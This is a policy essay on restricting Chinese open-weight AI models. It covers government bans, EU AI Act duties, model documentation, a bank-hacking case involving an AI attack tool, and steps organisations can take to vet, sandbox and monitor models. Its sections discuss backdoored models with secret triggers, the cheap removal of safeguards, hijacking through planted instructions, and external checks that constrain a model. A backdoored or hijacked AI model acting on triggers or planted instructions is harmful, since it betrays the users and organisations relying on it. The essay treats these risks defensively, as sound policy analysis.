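- impose costs on developers that illicitly extract American models' abilities;
- set durable rules and work with allies.

The chairmen spend about eight of the chapter's twelve pages on finding and defending against Chinese models, under the second and third headings. Both tasks would be necessary with or without a ban.

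### Restrictions in Europe and Asia

Other governments restricted DeepSeek long before the American order, mostly in early 2025. They had two kinds of reasons, which led to different restrictions.

| Who acted | What it did | Main ground |
|---|---|---|
| Italy's data protection authority, January 2025 | Ordered DeepSeek to stop processing Italian users' data | Data protection |
| Berlin's data protection commissioner, June 2025 | Reported the app to Apple and Google as illegal content | Unlawful transfers of data to China |
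| South Korea's privacy regulator, February 2025 | Had new downloads of the app suspended | Data protection |
| South Korea's foreign, trade and defence ministries, February 2025 | Blocked the service on government computers | Data collection and leaks |
| Taiwan's government, early 2025 | Barred government agencies from using it | Information security |

The Italian authority acted after DeepSeek replied that it did not operate in Italy and that European law did not apply to it. In Germany, the Berlin commissioner asked the company to withdraw its app or meet the EU's conditions for sending personal data abroad. When the company did neither, she used a procedure that requires app stores to consider a complaint but leaves the decision to them.

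A company can satisfy a data protection regulator by changing its practices. DeepSeek's app returned to South Korean app stores in April 2025, after the company revised its privacy policy and agreed to make corrections. Italy treated OpenAI similarly in 2023, when it blocked ChatGPT and allowed it back about a month later. Data protection rules apply to American and Chinese companies alike, and regulators can check whether a company has complied.

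DeepSeek has no similar way to end a security ban based on Chinese law, because it cannot change that law. It can only move, sell the business or convince officials that the risk is small. Data protection rules have a different gap, since they barely cover DeepSeek's role when customers host the model themselves.

### China's own restrictions

China limits foreign models by controlling who can offer a public service. Foreign companies that want to serve the Chinese public must go through the same security assessment and registration as DeepSeek, and China's internet filters block ChatGPT. American companies have also restricted Chinese access to their models. OpenAI cut off API access from mainland China in July 2024, and Anthropic stopped serving companies under majority Chinese ownership in September 2025.

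China called the DHS order an example of "overstretching" national security. Foreign ministry spokesperson Mao Ning said China would protect its companies' legitimate rights and interests, according to an Associated Press story published by Boston 25 News. In the week before that statement, Beijing had itself proposed limits on exporting certain advanced AI models.

The proposal was still a draft, but it could matter more to foreign users than the American order does. A company that had already downloaded a Chinese model could keep running it but might not be able to get the next version, even if that version fixed a security flaw. The company would then have to repair the old weights itself or switch models. The possibility of restrictions already seems to have affected developers, including Alibaba, which withheld the weights of its latest flagship Qwen model.

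In January 2025, the Biden administration issued a rule that controlled exports of the weights of the most powerful closed models but exempted open ones. In May, the Trump administration announced that it would rescind the rule. A Chinese control on open weights would go further, because publishing a file on a site such as Hugging Face makes it available in almost every country at once.

Chinese export controls on AI models would make it harder for foreign companies to stay current, but could also reduce the number of powerful new models that criminals can download. Western governments that fear both dependence on Chinese models and free access to dangerous ones may therefore find the controls partly useful.

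### What origin rules can protect against

The strongest reason to consider a developer's country is that its government can compel the developer to act. China's National Intelligence Law of 2017 requires organisations and citizens to support and cooperate with state intelligence work. A contract cannot release DeepSeek, a Chinese company, from that duty, and a foreign customer would probably never learn that officials had invoked it. Testing the model cannot show what the government might later require the company to do with customers' data.

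This argument is much weaker for self-hosted models, although officials could have demanded a backdoor before release. Other governments can compel companies too. Section 702 of America's Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act lets the US government require American providers to hand over foreigners' communications, so a German ministry has reason to be careful with Claude or ChatGPT. American companies can challenge these demands in court, and a special court reviews the programme each year. Chinese companies have no comparable protection, so the risks are not equal, but a government applying an origin rule consistently would assess both.

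A model's origin can also help officials judge its risk when tests are weak. Suppose an official believes that one model has a 1% chance of containing a backdoor and another a 0.1% chance, because of what each developer's government could demand. A clean result from a scanner that catches about a fifth of backdoors lowers those chances to roughly 0.8% and 0.08%, so the official still has good reason to prefer the second model. If the scanner caught 99% of backdoors, a clean result would make both chances so small that the difference would hardly matter.

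But the official in this example has to guess the starting figures, because no one has confirmed a deliberate backdoor in a major developer's model from any country. A tenfold difference in the guess changes the answer tenfold. Origin is also a poor guide to accidental flaws. In Booz Allen's tests, Kimi, from the Chinese developer Moonshot, wrote the least vulnerable code.

The House chairmen's main argument is the danger of acting late. Besides Huawei, they cite the Chinese drone maker DJI. Police departments, farmers and power companies across the country already depended on its drones by the time the federal government restricted new foreign-made drone models in December 2025.

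Restricting a model early also costs money. Suppose a Chinese model saves a company $200,000 a year, and removing it after three years would cost $1 million more than never having adopted it. Avoiding the model means losing $600,000 in savings, so on cost alone it is worthwhile only if the chance of having to remove the model is above 60%. Any harm the model did in the meantime would lower that threshold. The case for early restriction is much stronger where a model is deeply embedded than where a company can switch quickly, as DoorDash said it could for most of its uses. A company can also reduce the cost of removal by keeping records of where it uses each model.

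### What origin rules cannot do

Governments cannot recall model weights that people have already copied, and restricting models by origin has the least effect on people who ignore the law. The House report describes breaches at several of South Korea's largest banks in late September and early October 2026. According to press accounts it cites, the attacker used a Chinese hacking tool powered by a DeepSeek model. By then, South Korean ministries had blocked DeepSeek on their own computers for more than a year and a half, but those blocks could not have protected the banks.

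Supporters of the DHS order can fairly reply that it is meant to protect the government's own systems rather than to stop criminals. Purchasing rules can do that even when copies of the models are widely available. A wider ban would reduce use without ending it, since large companies tend to obey the law. The ban's effect would depend heavily on the duties placed on companies that host or build on these models.

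Competitors stand to gain from a ban. In March 2025, OpenAI urged the US government to encourage allied countries to ban Chinese models that it considered a threat to privacy and security. With fewer cheap models available, American developers could charge more, which would hurt the poorest customers most. But a policy is not wrong just because a company benefits from it, and the firms that oppose a ban have interests too. Officials can reduce these problems by basing a restriction on evidence from sources other than competitors, and by supporting American open-weight models before removing the Chinese ones.

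A general ban in the United States might also violate the First Amendment's protection of free speech. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), a federal appeals court held that this protection covers computer source code, but it is much less clear whether it covers model weights, which people cannot read. Americans also have some right to receive ideas from abroad. In *Lamont v. Postmaster General* (1965), the Supreme Court struck down a law that required the post office to hold foreign communist propaganda until the addressee asked for it.

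The government's best precedent is *TikTok v. Garland* (2025), in which the Supreme Court upheld a law that required TikTok's Chinese owner to sell the app or see it banned. The Court relied on the amount of personal data that China could obtain from the app's 170 million American users. That reasoning applies well to DeepSeek's app, but not to a self-hosted model that sends nothing to China. The government would have to justify banning the weights by citing security flaws or the model's political slant, and a ban based on slant would look like a ban on ideas.

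National security law allows some general bans on software. In 2024, the Commerce Department banned Kaspersky from selling its antivirus software in the United States. But Kaspersky's software had deep access to customers' computers and received constant updates from the company, while downloaded model weights receive none. The DHS order raises few of these questions, because the government can largely choose what it buys and runs.

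An origin rule also doesn't make domestic models easier to inspect. xAI scored less than half of what DeepSeek did in Stanford CRFM's 2025 transparency index, so an agency that replaced DeepSeek with xAI's Grok would probably know less about how its model was built. But American courts and regulators can compel xAI to produce records. An agency that wants to inspect everything could use a fully open model such as Olmo, if Olmo performs well enough for the task.

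### Comparing origin, disclosure and test results

A government can base its rules on a model's origin, its developer's disclosures or its test results. The table shows how each approach would treat the same cases.

| Case | Origin rule | Disclosure rule | Rule based on tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| An app sends prompts to China | Catches it if the developer is on the list | Catches it if providers must say where data go | Can detect the traffic, but not what happens to the data afterwards |
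| A model has a backdoor with a secret trigger | Blocks it only if the developer is on the list | Usually misses it | Usually misses it |
| An American product uses Kimi without saying so | Covers it on paper, but someone has to find out | Catches it if the supplier is honest | May reveal it, especially if testers can get the weights |
| A domestic developer skips safety tests | Misses it | Reveals the missing results | Can find some of the resulting dangers |
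| An open-weight model can write working cyberattacks | Keeps it from law-abiding users, but not attackers | Helps only if the developer reports the ability | Can measure the ability, but often after release |
| A Chinese model runs safely on an isolated server | Blocks it anyway | Allows it if the documents are complete | Allows it if it passes |

Origin rules are quick and cheap to apply when the developer is known, and do not depend on its honesty. Unlike disclosure rules and tests, they directly address what a government might later compel a company to do. Disclosure rules treat all developers alike but depend on truthful answers. Tests provide the best evidence of what a model can do, but a pass has to expire when the model or its set-up changes.

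The federal government already uses a disclosure rule alongside the DeepSeek order. On 19 October 2026, the day the order became public, a new GSA contract clause took effect for language models that handle government data. According to Legal 500's *GSA’s New AI Contracting Clause* (2026), suppliers must give notice of incidents and model changes, and plan for moving or deleting the data. A supplier is responsible even if another company developed the model, and it may have to ask that company about changes made for a foreign government. Under this clause, unlike the DHS order, an agency would also learn something about American models.

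Combining the rules would also allow narrower restrictions. A government could bar hosted services from countries whose laws give officials easy access to data, because no test of the model can remove that risk. For self-hosted weights, it could treat origin as a reason to require more evidence and safeguards, such as independent security tests, a record of the base model and limits on network access. These requirements would be slower and more expensive to apply than a ban, and small agencies might reasonably decide the savings from a cheap model do not justify the effort.

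Britain's treatment of Huawei shows how a government can move from inspection to a ban. For years, Britain let carriers use Huawei's equipment under inspection, even though inspectors found serious flaws. In July 2020, it banned new purchases for 5G networks and ordered carriers to remove existing Huawei 5G equipment by the end of 2027. It acted after American sanctions forced Huawei to change its chip supply, which made British security officials doubt that they could still assess the products properly.

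## Who is responsible once a model's weights are public?

Nobody can recall a model's weights once they are public, whereas Britain could order carriers to remove Huawei's equipment. If a developer deletes the files it posted, existing copies keep working, and anyone who has one can post it again. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) therefore calls release one-directional, because a developer can open a closed model later but cannot undo the release.

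After release, much of the remaining power to prevent harm belongs to companies that did not build the model and may know little about it.

### From the developer to the end user

Suppose a Chinese developer posts a model's weights on Hugging Face. A French cloud company hosts the model, a Spanish startup trains a copy further to answer hotel guests' questions, and a German software firm sells the startup's version to hotels. The table shows what each party knows, what it can change and what it owes under the EU's AI Act.

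| Party | What it knows | What it can change | Main duty under the AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | How it trained and tested the model, but not how people use their copies | Future versions | Copyright policy and training summary; more if the licence is not open or the model poses systemic risk |
| Download site | What people upload, and how often others download it | Can remove files or require users to identify themselves | None as a provider just for storing someone else's model |
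| Cloud host | Its customers, their traffic and the version it runs | The version, the filters and who has access | Usually none as a provider if it offers the model under the developer's name |
| Maker of a derivative | Its own training data and tests, plus whatever the developer published | The weights of its own version | A provider's duties, limited to its changes, if those are large enough |
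| Company selling a product | The product's purpose, instructions and customers | The choice of model, its permissions and any human checks | Telling people they are dealing with AI; more for high-risk uses from December 2027 |
| End user | What they asked and what happened next | Whether to rely on the answer | None for purely private use |

A German startup that builds a product on a model with public weights can change almost everything about that product but may know nothing about the model's original training data. The developer, which knows the most about the model, cannot change the startup's copy.

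The Act is meant to close this gap by having model developers pass documentation to the companies that build on their models. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026) explains that these companies must obtain the documentation and account for the model's known limitations when managing risk. But because of the exemption for open-source models, the German firm may get no such documentation and have to find the limitations through its own tests.

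Anyone who substantially modifies a high-risk AI system, such as one that screens job applicants, also becomes its provider, the party that owes the Act's main duties. *One Checkpoint, Many Runs* (2026) notes that retraining counts as a substantial modification only if the original provider did not plan for it in the system's initial assessment.

These duties mostly concern documentation and testing, and do not settle who pays when a model causes harm. *Beyond Training* (2026) cites the view that the Act leaves accountability for harm after deployment largely unresolved. Other EU laws, including those on product liability and online platforms, may add duties for hosts and sellers.

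### When does a modifier become the provider?

The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) treat anyone who modifies a model, such as the Spanish startup, as the provider of a new model only if the modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. Their rough test is whether the modification used more than a third of the computing power that went into training the original.

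Few modifiers come close to the threshold. On the earlier estimate, training the larger DeepSeek-V4 model took about 9.4 × 10²⁴ operations, so the threshold would be about 3.1 × 10²⁴. To reach it, the startup would have to train that model on more than 10 trillion further tokens. Fine-tuning on 100 million tokens would use about 0.0003% of the original compute. Cursor's Composer 2 is an exception, since Cursor's own training used about nine times the threshold.

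If the modifier does not know the original compute and cannot estimate it, the threshold for becoming a provider is instead a third of 10²⁵ operations for a model with systemic risk, and a third of 10²³ for any other. If DeepSeek-V4 were in the second group and DeepSeek had published too little for an estimate, the threshold would fall to about 3.3 × 10²², roughly a ninety-fourth of its normal level. When a developer discloses too little, customers who modify its model can therefore become providers after using much less compute.

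Someone who becomes a provider by modifying a model has to document only their own changes. *Governance-as-Code* (2026) lists what a company building on a model controls: the fine-tuning data, the data used to shape the model's behaviour, and any documents the system searches for answers. But if the original model poses systemic risk, the Commission presumes that the modified one does too, and the new provider must notify the Commission and take on all the safety duties.

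Compute is a poor measure of the change that matters most for safety, which is the removal of a model's safeguards. The House Committee on Homeland Security puts the cost of stripping them from Z.ai's newest model at a few thousand dollars of computing, a tiny fraction of the cost of training it. The EU's test for when a modifier becomes a provider is whether the modification uses more than one-third of the original training compute. That test is only indicative, so the European Commission could argue that removing safeguards significantly changes a model's systemic risk. However, in its FAQ, the Commission tells modifiers that they become providers specifically when they pass one-third. The guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle the question.

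A developer can also shift its duties to companies that build on its model. If the developer clearly excludes the EU from the places where people may use the model, a company that still builds it into a product for the EU market becomes the model's provider. That company would then have to explain to regulators how the model was trained, even though it took no part in the training.

### How licence terms get lost

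A developer can try to control later use through a licence or an acceptable use policy, which lists prohibited uses such as fraud or weapons development. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026) examined the 500 most-downloaded models on Hugging Face in January. It found a licence for 85% of them but an acceptable use policy for only 21%.

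A model's licence can also conflict with its developer's usage policy. About 61% of the models have permissive licences such as Apache 2.0, which lets people use, change and share a model on very broad terms. Alibaba has a usage policy for Qwen, but it releases most Qwen models under Apache 2.0, and their model cards do not mention the policy. Chae and colleagues point out that American courts are generally sceptical of terms that users could find only by following a link. The licence may also have a weak legal basis, because copyright requires a human author and software sets a model's weights.

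Restrictions on a model's use can disappear when someone shares a derivative. If the Chinese developer forbids using its model for surveillance, and the Spanish startup uploads its own version under Apache 2.0 without mentioning the ban, the German firm may never learn of it. Tse and colleagues cite research that found people do not reliably keep such restrictions when they re-upload derivatives.

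The Commission's guidelines give developers some room to write better licences. A licence can include proportionate safety restrictions and still qualify for the open-source exemption, but not if it charges for use or requires large users to get a separate licence. Clearer terms would help companies that want to comply but do little about criminals, whom the original developer usually cannot detect.

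### What model cards leave out

Almost every model in the sample had a model card, but about a quarter of the models had no safety-specific fields. Many warnings were too general to use, such as a statement that a model "may generate harmful content". The German firm cannot learn from this which requests the developer tried or how often the model failed.

Chae and colleagues also searched the cards for safety-related words. They found terms from their information security list in 288 cards, and terms from their list on chemical, biological and nuclear dangers in 256. Those counts are probably too high, since both lists include "capabilities", which also appears in ordinary descriptions of what a model can do. More popular models did not have more safety documentation, so a buyer cannot assume that a model with many downloads is well documented.

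Model cards rarely name the other models that shaped the training data, so a developer who builds on a model may not know where it learned to refuse certain requests.

Chae and colleagues propose a safety card that asks for:

- the base model, its version and any models that supplied training data or feedback;
- how the developer trained the model to behave safely, and whether people checked feedback from other models;
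- how the model responded to harmful requests, including rephrased ones and jailbreaks, with the size of the test;
- known failures and risks that nobody tested.

The maker of a derivative would have to update the card and repeat the safety tests instead of copying the original. This need not take long. *One Checkpoint, Many Runs* reports that a full audit of fine-tuning methods like its own takes minutes to hours of computing.

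Developers would still fill in the card themselves and could leave out bad results. Chae and colleagues suggest outside audits and checks by download sites. Specific claims on the card would at least be easier to disprove, because the German firm could repeat the tests.

### The South Korean bank breaches

The attacker in the South Korean breaches cited by the House report stole customer data from banks and other lenders. By 5 October 2026, seven firms had reported leaks affecting more than 67,000 people, according to The Korea Times' *AI-powered attacks on banks expose technological lag in Korea's financial cyber defenses* (2026).

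CrowdStrike linked the attacks on South Korean banks to Artex, an open-source security-testing tool from China that relies on a language model the user chooses. The Korea Times' *Korea intensifies efforts to track hackers behind bank cyberattacks* (2026) reports that Artex ran mainly on DeepSeek V4.1-Flash. The attacker also used Z.ai's GLM-5.3 and the American model Grok 4.6 through Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool. The attacker asked Claude where criminals usually sell stolen Korean data, according to The Business Times' *China-based suspect in South Korea bank hacks used AI, Claude tools* (2026). CrowdStrike has not tied the attacks to a known group, and Mint's *South Korea bank hacks* reports that authorities had not definitively established that AI carried them out.

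According to The Paypers' *ARTEX agentic tool used in attacks on Korean banks* (2026), the attacker probably reached the DeepSeek model through a reseller or another go-between. If so, a company was running the model and could have monitored the requests, so DeepSeek's decision to publish its weights may have mattered less than it first appears. The go-between could have checked its customer's identity, looked for signs of an attack and closed the account. If it passed the requests on to DeepSeek's own service, DeepSeek could have blocked them too, though it might have seen only the go-between's account.

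After CrowdStrike published its findings, Artex's developer stopped releasing the tool and denied responsibility for illegal use, Goh reports in *Chinese developer makes ARTEX AI agent closed-source after Korean bank hack*. Korea JoongAng Daily's *Chinese AI tool linked to Korean bank hacks halts public updates* points out that people can keep using copies they have already downloaded, so the withdrawal came too late to help. People can also keep using model weights they have already downloaded.

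Blocking DeepSeek alone might not have stopped the attacker, since Artex also works with models from OpenAI and Anthropic, according to The Korea Times' *How AI emerged as new threat in Korea's bank hacking crisis* (2026). But CrowdStrike judged that the attacker had limited technical skill. An unskilled attacker depends heavily on the model, so one that refused more often could have made the attack much harder.

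The banks had the most reliable chance to prevent the harm. The attacker got in through less protected systems used by staff, contractors and loan agents, and better protection there would have helped regardless of which model the attacker used. Shinhan, KB Kookmin and Hana together spent nearly 124 billion won (about $92 million) on information security the year before. South Korean regulators are now considering looser rules on separating banks' networks so that banks can use more AI in their defences.

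### Should hosts guarantee the models they run?

In July 2026, Axios reported that the White House had discussed an executive order on American companies that host Chinese models. The order would have let a company host such a model only if it guaranteed the model's security and accepted legal responsibility for any security problems, according to the Hindustan Times' summary of the Axios story, *Trump administration weighs blocking US access to Chinese AI models*. Officials had already dropped some proposals, and it is unclear whether this was one of them. No such order appears to have been issued by early December.

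It makes sense to give hosts some responsibility because they can see traffic, limit a model's access to other systems and install a corrected version for every customer at once. Liability would give them a reason to do these things well.

A host cannot guarantee that a model is safe, however, because no test can rule out a hidden backdoor. Suppose a host earns $2 million a year from a Chinese model and estimates a 1% yearly chance of a $500 million claim. Its expected loss is $5 million a year, so it would stop offering the model even though a claim is very unlikely. A large cloud company might be able to insure against the risk, but a small host probably could not. A duty to take stated precautions, such as testing each version and keeping logs, would reward careful hosts without making them liable for backdoors that their tests could not detect.

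Customers could also easily avoid the rule by running the weights themselves or using a host abroad, which would leave fewer American companies able to monitor the traffic. Retrained derivatives such as Composer 2 would be as hard to classify under this rule as under other origin rules.

### Should companies disclose which Chinese models they use?

The Trump administration has also considered requiring American companies to list the Chinese models they use on their websites. *Trump administration weighs forcing US firms to disclose Chinese AI use*, a November Reuters story in The Straits Times, reports that the Treasury and the White House science office had discussed the plan. Reuters could not tell whether it was gaining support or would become a formal rule.

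Disclosure would cost much less than a hosting guarantee and would leave companies free to use the models. It would help most in cases like Cursor's, where customers did not know which model they were using. Airbnb's use of Qwen was already public, so disclosure would add little there.

Reuters reports that the plan is meant to embarrass companies into relying less on Chinese models, which gives them a reason not to look closely at their suppliers' products. If the rule covered only known uses, a company that never asked its suppliers would have nothing to report. Requiring a thorough search would quickly become expensive for a company like DoorDash, which had approved 25 Chinese model families. A list that didn't describe how each model is used would also fail to distinguish a self-hosted model that sorts support tickets from an app that sends customers' messages to China.

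The federal government might have to include itself on such a list. Reuters reported in September that a government website was using an Alibaba model to help people search proposed regulations.

A more useful rule would cover models from every country and require companies to disclose the base model, its version, who hosts it and where the data go. Customers could then check whether a newly discovered flaw affects a product they use. Companies could give the more sensitive details to regulators and business customers privately, since a public list of exact versions might help attackers choose targets.

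### A framework for releasing weights

Tse and colleagues' framework, published in November 2026, starts earlier, with the decision to release. Concordia AI, a Chinese safety organisation, wrote it with Z.ai, the developer of GLM. Before release, it asks developers to:

1. filter dangerous material out of the training data, because attackers find it harder to restore knowledge a model never had than to undo a refusal;
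2. try to strip the model's safeguards and bring out its most dangerous abilities, as a well-funded attacker would, and give auditors full access to the weights;
3. compare the result with what people can already do using other models and tools;
4. assign the model to a green, yellow or red zone.

Under the framework, the developer can release a green model in full. A yellow model needs limits, such as access for approved researchers or a period when people can use it only through an API. The developer should suspend the release of a red model. The framework sets stricter limits on dangerous abilities for open-weight models than for closed ones, because nobody can switch off an open-weight model. Developers should also repeat the relevant tests after any important change to the training data, methods or tools.

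The framework assigns much of the work after a model's release to download sites and hosts. They should check users' identities, watch for misuse where they can and make safety documents easy to find. The framework also recommends techniques for tracing derivative models and shared systems for reporting incidents. Companies that adapt or host a model need their own risk procedures. The framework leaves open who is responsible when someone modifies a model to cause harm.

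The framework is voluntary and sets no test scores at which a model moves from the yellow zone to the red, so developers largely decide for themselves which zone their models belong in. It cites GLM-5.3 as an example of staged release. Z.ai first gave the model to approved security partners, then offered it through an API, and published the weights last. Outside testers still found strong attack skills and weak refusals in the published model. The framework does not assign GLM-5.3 to a zone.

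The zones also depend on how well a society can withstand an attack. This varies by country, but a download is available almost everywhere at once. A developer in Beijing would therefore have to consider the least prepared places its model could reach, including a loan broker's website in Seoul. Staged release helps only if defenders learn what the model can do and have time to fix their systems before the weights come out.

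## How should an organisation decide whether to use such a model?

Few organisations have any say in how a developer releases a model, and no test or document can tell them everything it will do. They can still work out how much damage the model could cause in a particular job, and set up their systems so that the damage would be tolerable. A company, a public body or a research group can follow the same steps, whatever country the model comes from:

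1. Find the models already in use, including those inside bought software.
2. State the task and the worst plausible error.
3. Choose how to run the model, and check its files.
4. Test it on the organisation's own tasks.
5. Limit what it can reach.
6. Monitor it in use.
7. Plan its replacement.

### Find the models already in use

An engineer can download a model in minutes, and a supplier can build one into a product without mentioning it. Semafor's *The secret ingredients powering AI chatbots* describes consumer tools that run on a mixture of models, some of them Chinese. Pinterest, for example, uses a version of Qwen that it trained further on its own data.

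An organisation has to check several places to find where it uses such a model. It can scan servers for model files to find self-hosted copies, and check network logs for calls to outside services. Invoices show paid subscriptions but not free downloads. The organisation usually has to ask suppliers whether the software it buys from them uses the model.

The questions that the House Committee on Homeland Security and House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party (2026) sent to DoorDash in July make a good template for the inventory. The committees asked for each Chinese model's developer, exact version, compression or other changes, date and purpose of first use, and current status. They also asked where the model ran, where DoorDash got it and which hash the company used to check the files. An organisation should also record what data each model can read, what actions it can take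 and who is responsible for it. American federal contractors need much of this information anyway to find and report DeepSeek products.

An inventory of the AI models it uses lets an organisation quickly find the affected products when someone reports a flaw, though it does not make any model safer. The inventory soon goes out of date unless staff have to add an entry before they buy or install a model.

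### What to ask suppliers for

A buyer can ask for an AI bill of materials, a list of the models, datasets and software components inside a product. The G7 countries' cybersecurity agencies agreed on minimum contents for this list in May 2026 (ANSSI, *Software bill of materials (SBOM) for artificial intelligence*, 2026). For each model, the G7 Cybersecurity Working Group (2026) recommends listing the version, producer, licence, hash and known limitations. The list should also name any earlier model that the producer fine-tuned or distilled, and describe how data move between the product and outside services. Cursor's customers would have learned about Kimi from an accurate list of this kind.

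In July, the US cybersecurity agency (CISA) and 17 partner organisations published *2026 Minimum Elements for a Software Bill of Materials (SBOM)* (2026), which advises buyers to request a list of components for all software, including AI and cloud services. Suppliers should mark missing information as unknown, so that buyers don't take a blank to mean a component is absent. The lists should also be machine-readable, so that buyers can check them automatically against security warnings.

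Neither document is binding, though Morgan Lewis' *US CISA, G7 Partners in Europe and Asia Release Minimum Elements* (2026) says the G7 guidance could help companies meet some duties under the EU's AI Act. Smalley's *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (2026) reports that the House chairmen want an American AI bill of materials and a standard for recording where models come from. The accuracy of a bill of materials depends on the supplier's knowledge and honesty. The supplier's digital signature shows who wrote the list and that nobody has altered it since, but not that the list is correct.

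A contract can make the supplier liable for giving the buyer false answers. It should name the model and its compression level, require notice before either changes, and say where data go, how long the supplier keeps them and whether it may train on them. It should also cover incident reports, permission to test and help with moving to another supplier. These terms give the buyer a remedy after something goes wrong, but they do not change how the model behaves. An organisation that downloads weights under a licence such as Apache 2.0 has no such remedy, because the licence offers no warranty.

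### State the task and the worst plausible error

The worst plausible error depends on what the model is used for. A model that drafts replies to customers for an employee to check may only waste the employee's time. If the same model sends replies by itself, it could promise refunds the organisation does not owe or reveal another customer's address. The organisation should write down who such an error would hurt, how soon someone would notice and whether anyone could undo it.

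An organisation can assess the risk by imagining that an attacker writes everything the model produces, then asking what those outputs could do. This covers ordinary mistakes, backdoors and hijacking together. If the worst result is a misfiled letter, the organisation can use the model without knowing much about its training. If an output could lead to an emptied bank account, it needs a reliable check on what the model produces before any money moves.

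Some useful jobs fail this exercise. A hospital could not tolerate summaries of its patients' notes from a hostile model, but asking a doctor to reread every note would remove most of the benefit. The hospital would have to rely on evidence of how the model normally behaves, which is a good reason to prefer a well-documented model that many outsiders have tested.

### Choose how to run the model, and check its files

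Microsoft and the House chairmen broadly agree that self-hosting gives an organisation more control over its data but does not remove flaws in the model's weights. The chairmen add that self-hosting does not establish whether the files came from a trustworthy source or how the model will behave once it has access to source code and private data.

Self-hosting also requires staff who can keep the servers secure. A small charity without such staff may be safer with a reputable host, even though the host receives its data.

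An organisation that downloads a model should first check the file format. Some older formats can hold code as well as weights, and that code may run as soon as someone loads the file. Safetensors, a common replacement, holds only the weights and a description of how to arrange them.

The organisation should then compare the file's hash with the published one. An attacker who took over the developer's account could replace both the file and its hash, but a digital signature makes this harder. The developer signs the hash with a secret key, and users check the signature with a matching public key. Signing is not yet standard practice for models, according to *Operational Assurance for LLM-Based Systems under Governance Opacity* (Pinacho-Davidson, 2026).

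| Check | What it protects against | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Safe file format | Code hidden in the weights file | Separate scripts supplied with the model; hidden behaviour in the weights |
| Hash | A damaged or altered download | A file that was already harmful when the developer published it |
| Signature | A substitute from someone without the developer's key | A dishonest developer or a stolen key |

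None of these checks shows what the developer trained the model on. If the developer planted a backdoor, the model file could still be in a safe format, match its hash and carry a valid signature.

Signatures also depend on cryptography that may weaken. Newcomer's *Cybersecurity Fears & the Jensen Huang Scandal Make for a Volatile Week* reports that American agencies warned in early December 2026 that AI developers had found advances that could soon endanger current methods, though the agencies saw no immediate and widespread threat. Cloudflare's chief executive considers RSA and elliptic-curve methods the most affected, and signing tools commonly use both. An organisation can reduce its dependence on signatures by saving a copy of the model file and its hash on the day it first checks the file.

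### Test the model on the organisation's own tasks

The organisation should collect real examples of its work and agree on the right answers before it runs any model. It should then compare the model with its current process. If clerks misfile 5% of letters and a model misfiles 3%, the model is better, unless its mistakes are more serious.

DoorDash built a coding benchmark called DashBench for this purpose. In July, it said that a code-review system using Kimi K2.6 for simpler work and an American model for harder tasks had performed better and cost less than its previous set-up, which used Anthropic's Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.8. The result does not show how well Kimi would do alone. The House committees asked DoorDash for the test questions, scoring rules and any checks for contamination. They separately asked for evidence on security, which a coding score does not measure.

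The committees' list of security tests includes tests for altered files, behaviour that depends on a trigger, insecure code, data leaks, planted instructions and misuse of tools. For each test DoorDash had not run, the committees asked whether the company considered it irrelevant, relied on someone else's results, accepted the risk or used another safeguard. Any organisation could keep a similar record, so that someone has to justify each test it does not run.

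Pinacho-Davidson, a computer scientist at the University of Concepción in Chile, proposes a more formal method for organisations that cannot inspect a model or its developer. It has two stages:

1. **Test the model in general.** Software sends the model increasingly manipulative prompts and records harmful answers. The tester rates each problem's severity by the harm it could do and how hard it was to provoke. A dangerous answer to an ordinary question therefore counts as worse than one that required an elaborate jailbreak. The tester then makes a first estimate of risk, based on who will use the model and in which industry.
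2. **Test the finished application.** The tester uses the organisation's own rules, documents and typical users to see how those problems would play out in practice. Each important answer also produces a digitally signed report of the sources, software components and decisions behind it, which auditors can check later.

The paper does not test this method, so it offers no evidence that the method would find more faults than ordinary testing, or that two testers would give the same problem the same score.

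The advice to focus on the finished application still makes sense, because that is the part an organisation can inspect and change. The severity rating suits a public chatbot better than an agent that reads strangers' emails. Attackers will try to manipulate such an agent, so a weakness that takes skill to exploit can still be very serious.

### Limit what the model can reach

DoorDash told the House committees that it treats a model's inputs, outputs and proposed actions as untrusted. It also checks model files against their hashes, allows only secure file formats and relies on overlapping guardrails, according to the House report, which Uren quotes.

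Treating inputs as untrusted means assuming that any email or web page may contain planted instructions. Treating outputs as untrusted means other software handles the model's output as plain text and never automatically runs it as a command. The model can only propose actions, and a separate program checks each one against a list of permitted actions before carrying it out. This check has to be outside the model, because a hijacked model may ignore an instruction such as "never delete files".

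Overlapping guardrails help most when they fail for different reasons. If two guardrails each stop 90% of harmful actions and fail independently, only 1% get through. If both miss the same actions, 10% get through.

These are sensible precautions, but the account comes from DoorDash itself and does not show how strictly the company applies them. They also protect only against harm that comes through the model. Engadget's *DoorDash confirms user data was lost in AI-enabled data breach* reports that DoorDash announced in early December that intruders using AI tools had taken customers' phone numbers, home addresses and other data between 22 October and 25 November. The company did not connect the breach to the models it runs.

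An organisation can go further by isolating the model on a machine with no internet access, or one that can contact only a few approved addresses. The model should have its own account, with access to only the files and tools the task needs. These restrictions limit the harm a backdoor or hijacking could do, but they do not correct wrong answers, and a model allowed to email customers could still leak data in those emails.

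Human approval is a useful last check on irreversible actions. It works less well for routine ones, because an employee approving hundreds of requests a day will probably stop reading them closely.

### Monitor the model and plan its replacement

Logs should record what the model received, what it produced, which tools it called and which actions the system blocked. Rare problems need automatic alarms. Suppose an agent takes 10,000 actions a day and tries to contact an unknown server once in every 100,000 actions. A network block that logs each attempt would record one about every ten days, while a reviewer who read a random 1% of the actions would find one about every 1,000 days.

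Automatic alarms only catch what someone thought to look for, so people should also check a sample of ordinary outputs. Repeating a fixed set of test questions every week can reveal a change in a hosted model. Monitoring often finds harm only after it has happened, and its logs may contain confidential data that must be protected.

The organisation also needs a way to stop using the model. It should test a second model in advance and write its software so that it can change models without rebuilding the product. It should also keep its fine-tuning data, because it can use them to train a replacement but usually cannot transfer the altered weights to a different model. It can check whether the plan is realistic by sending a small share of the work to the second model. It should prepare early, since DoorDash estimated that replacing one embedded model would take up to six months.

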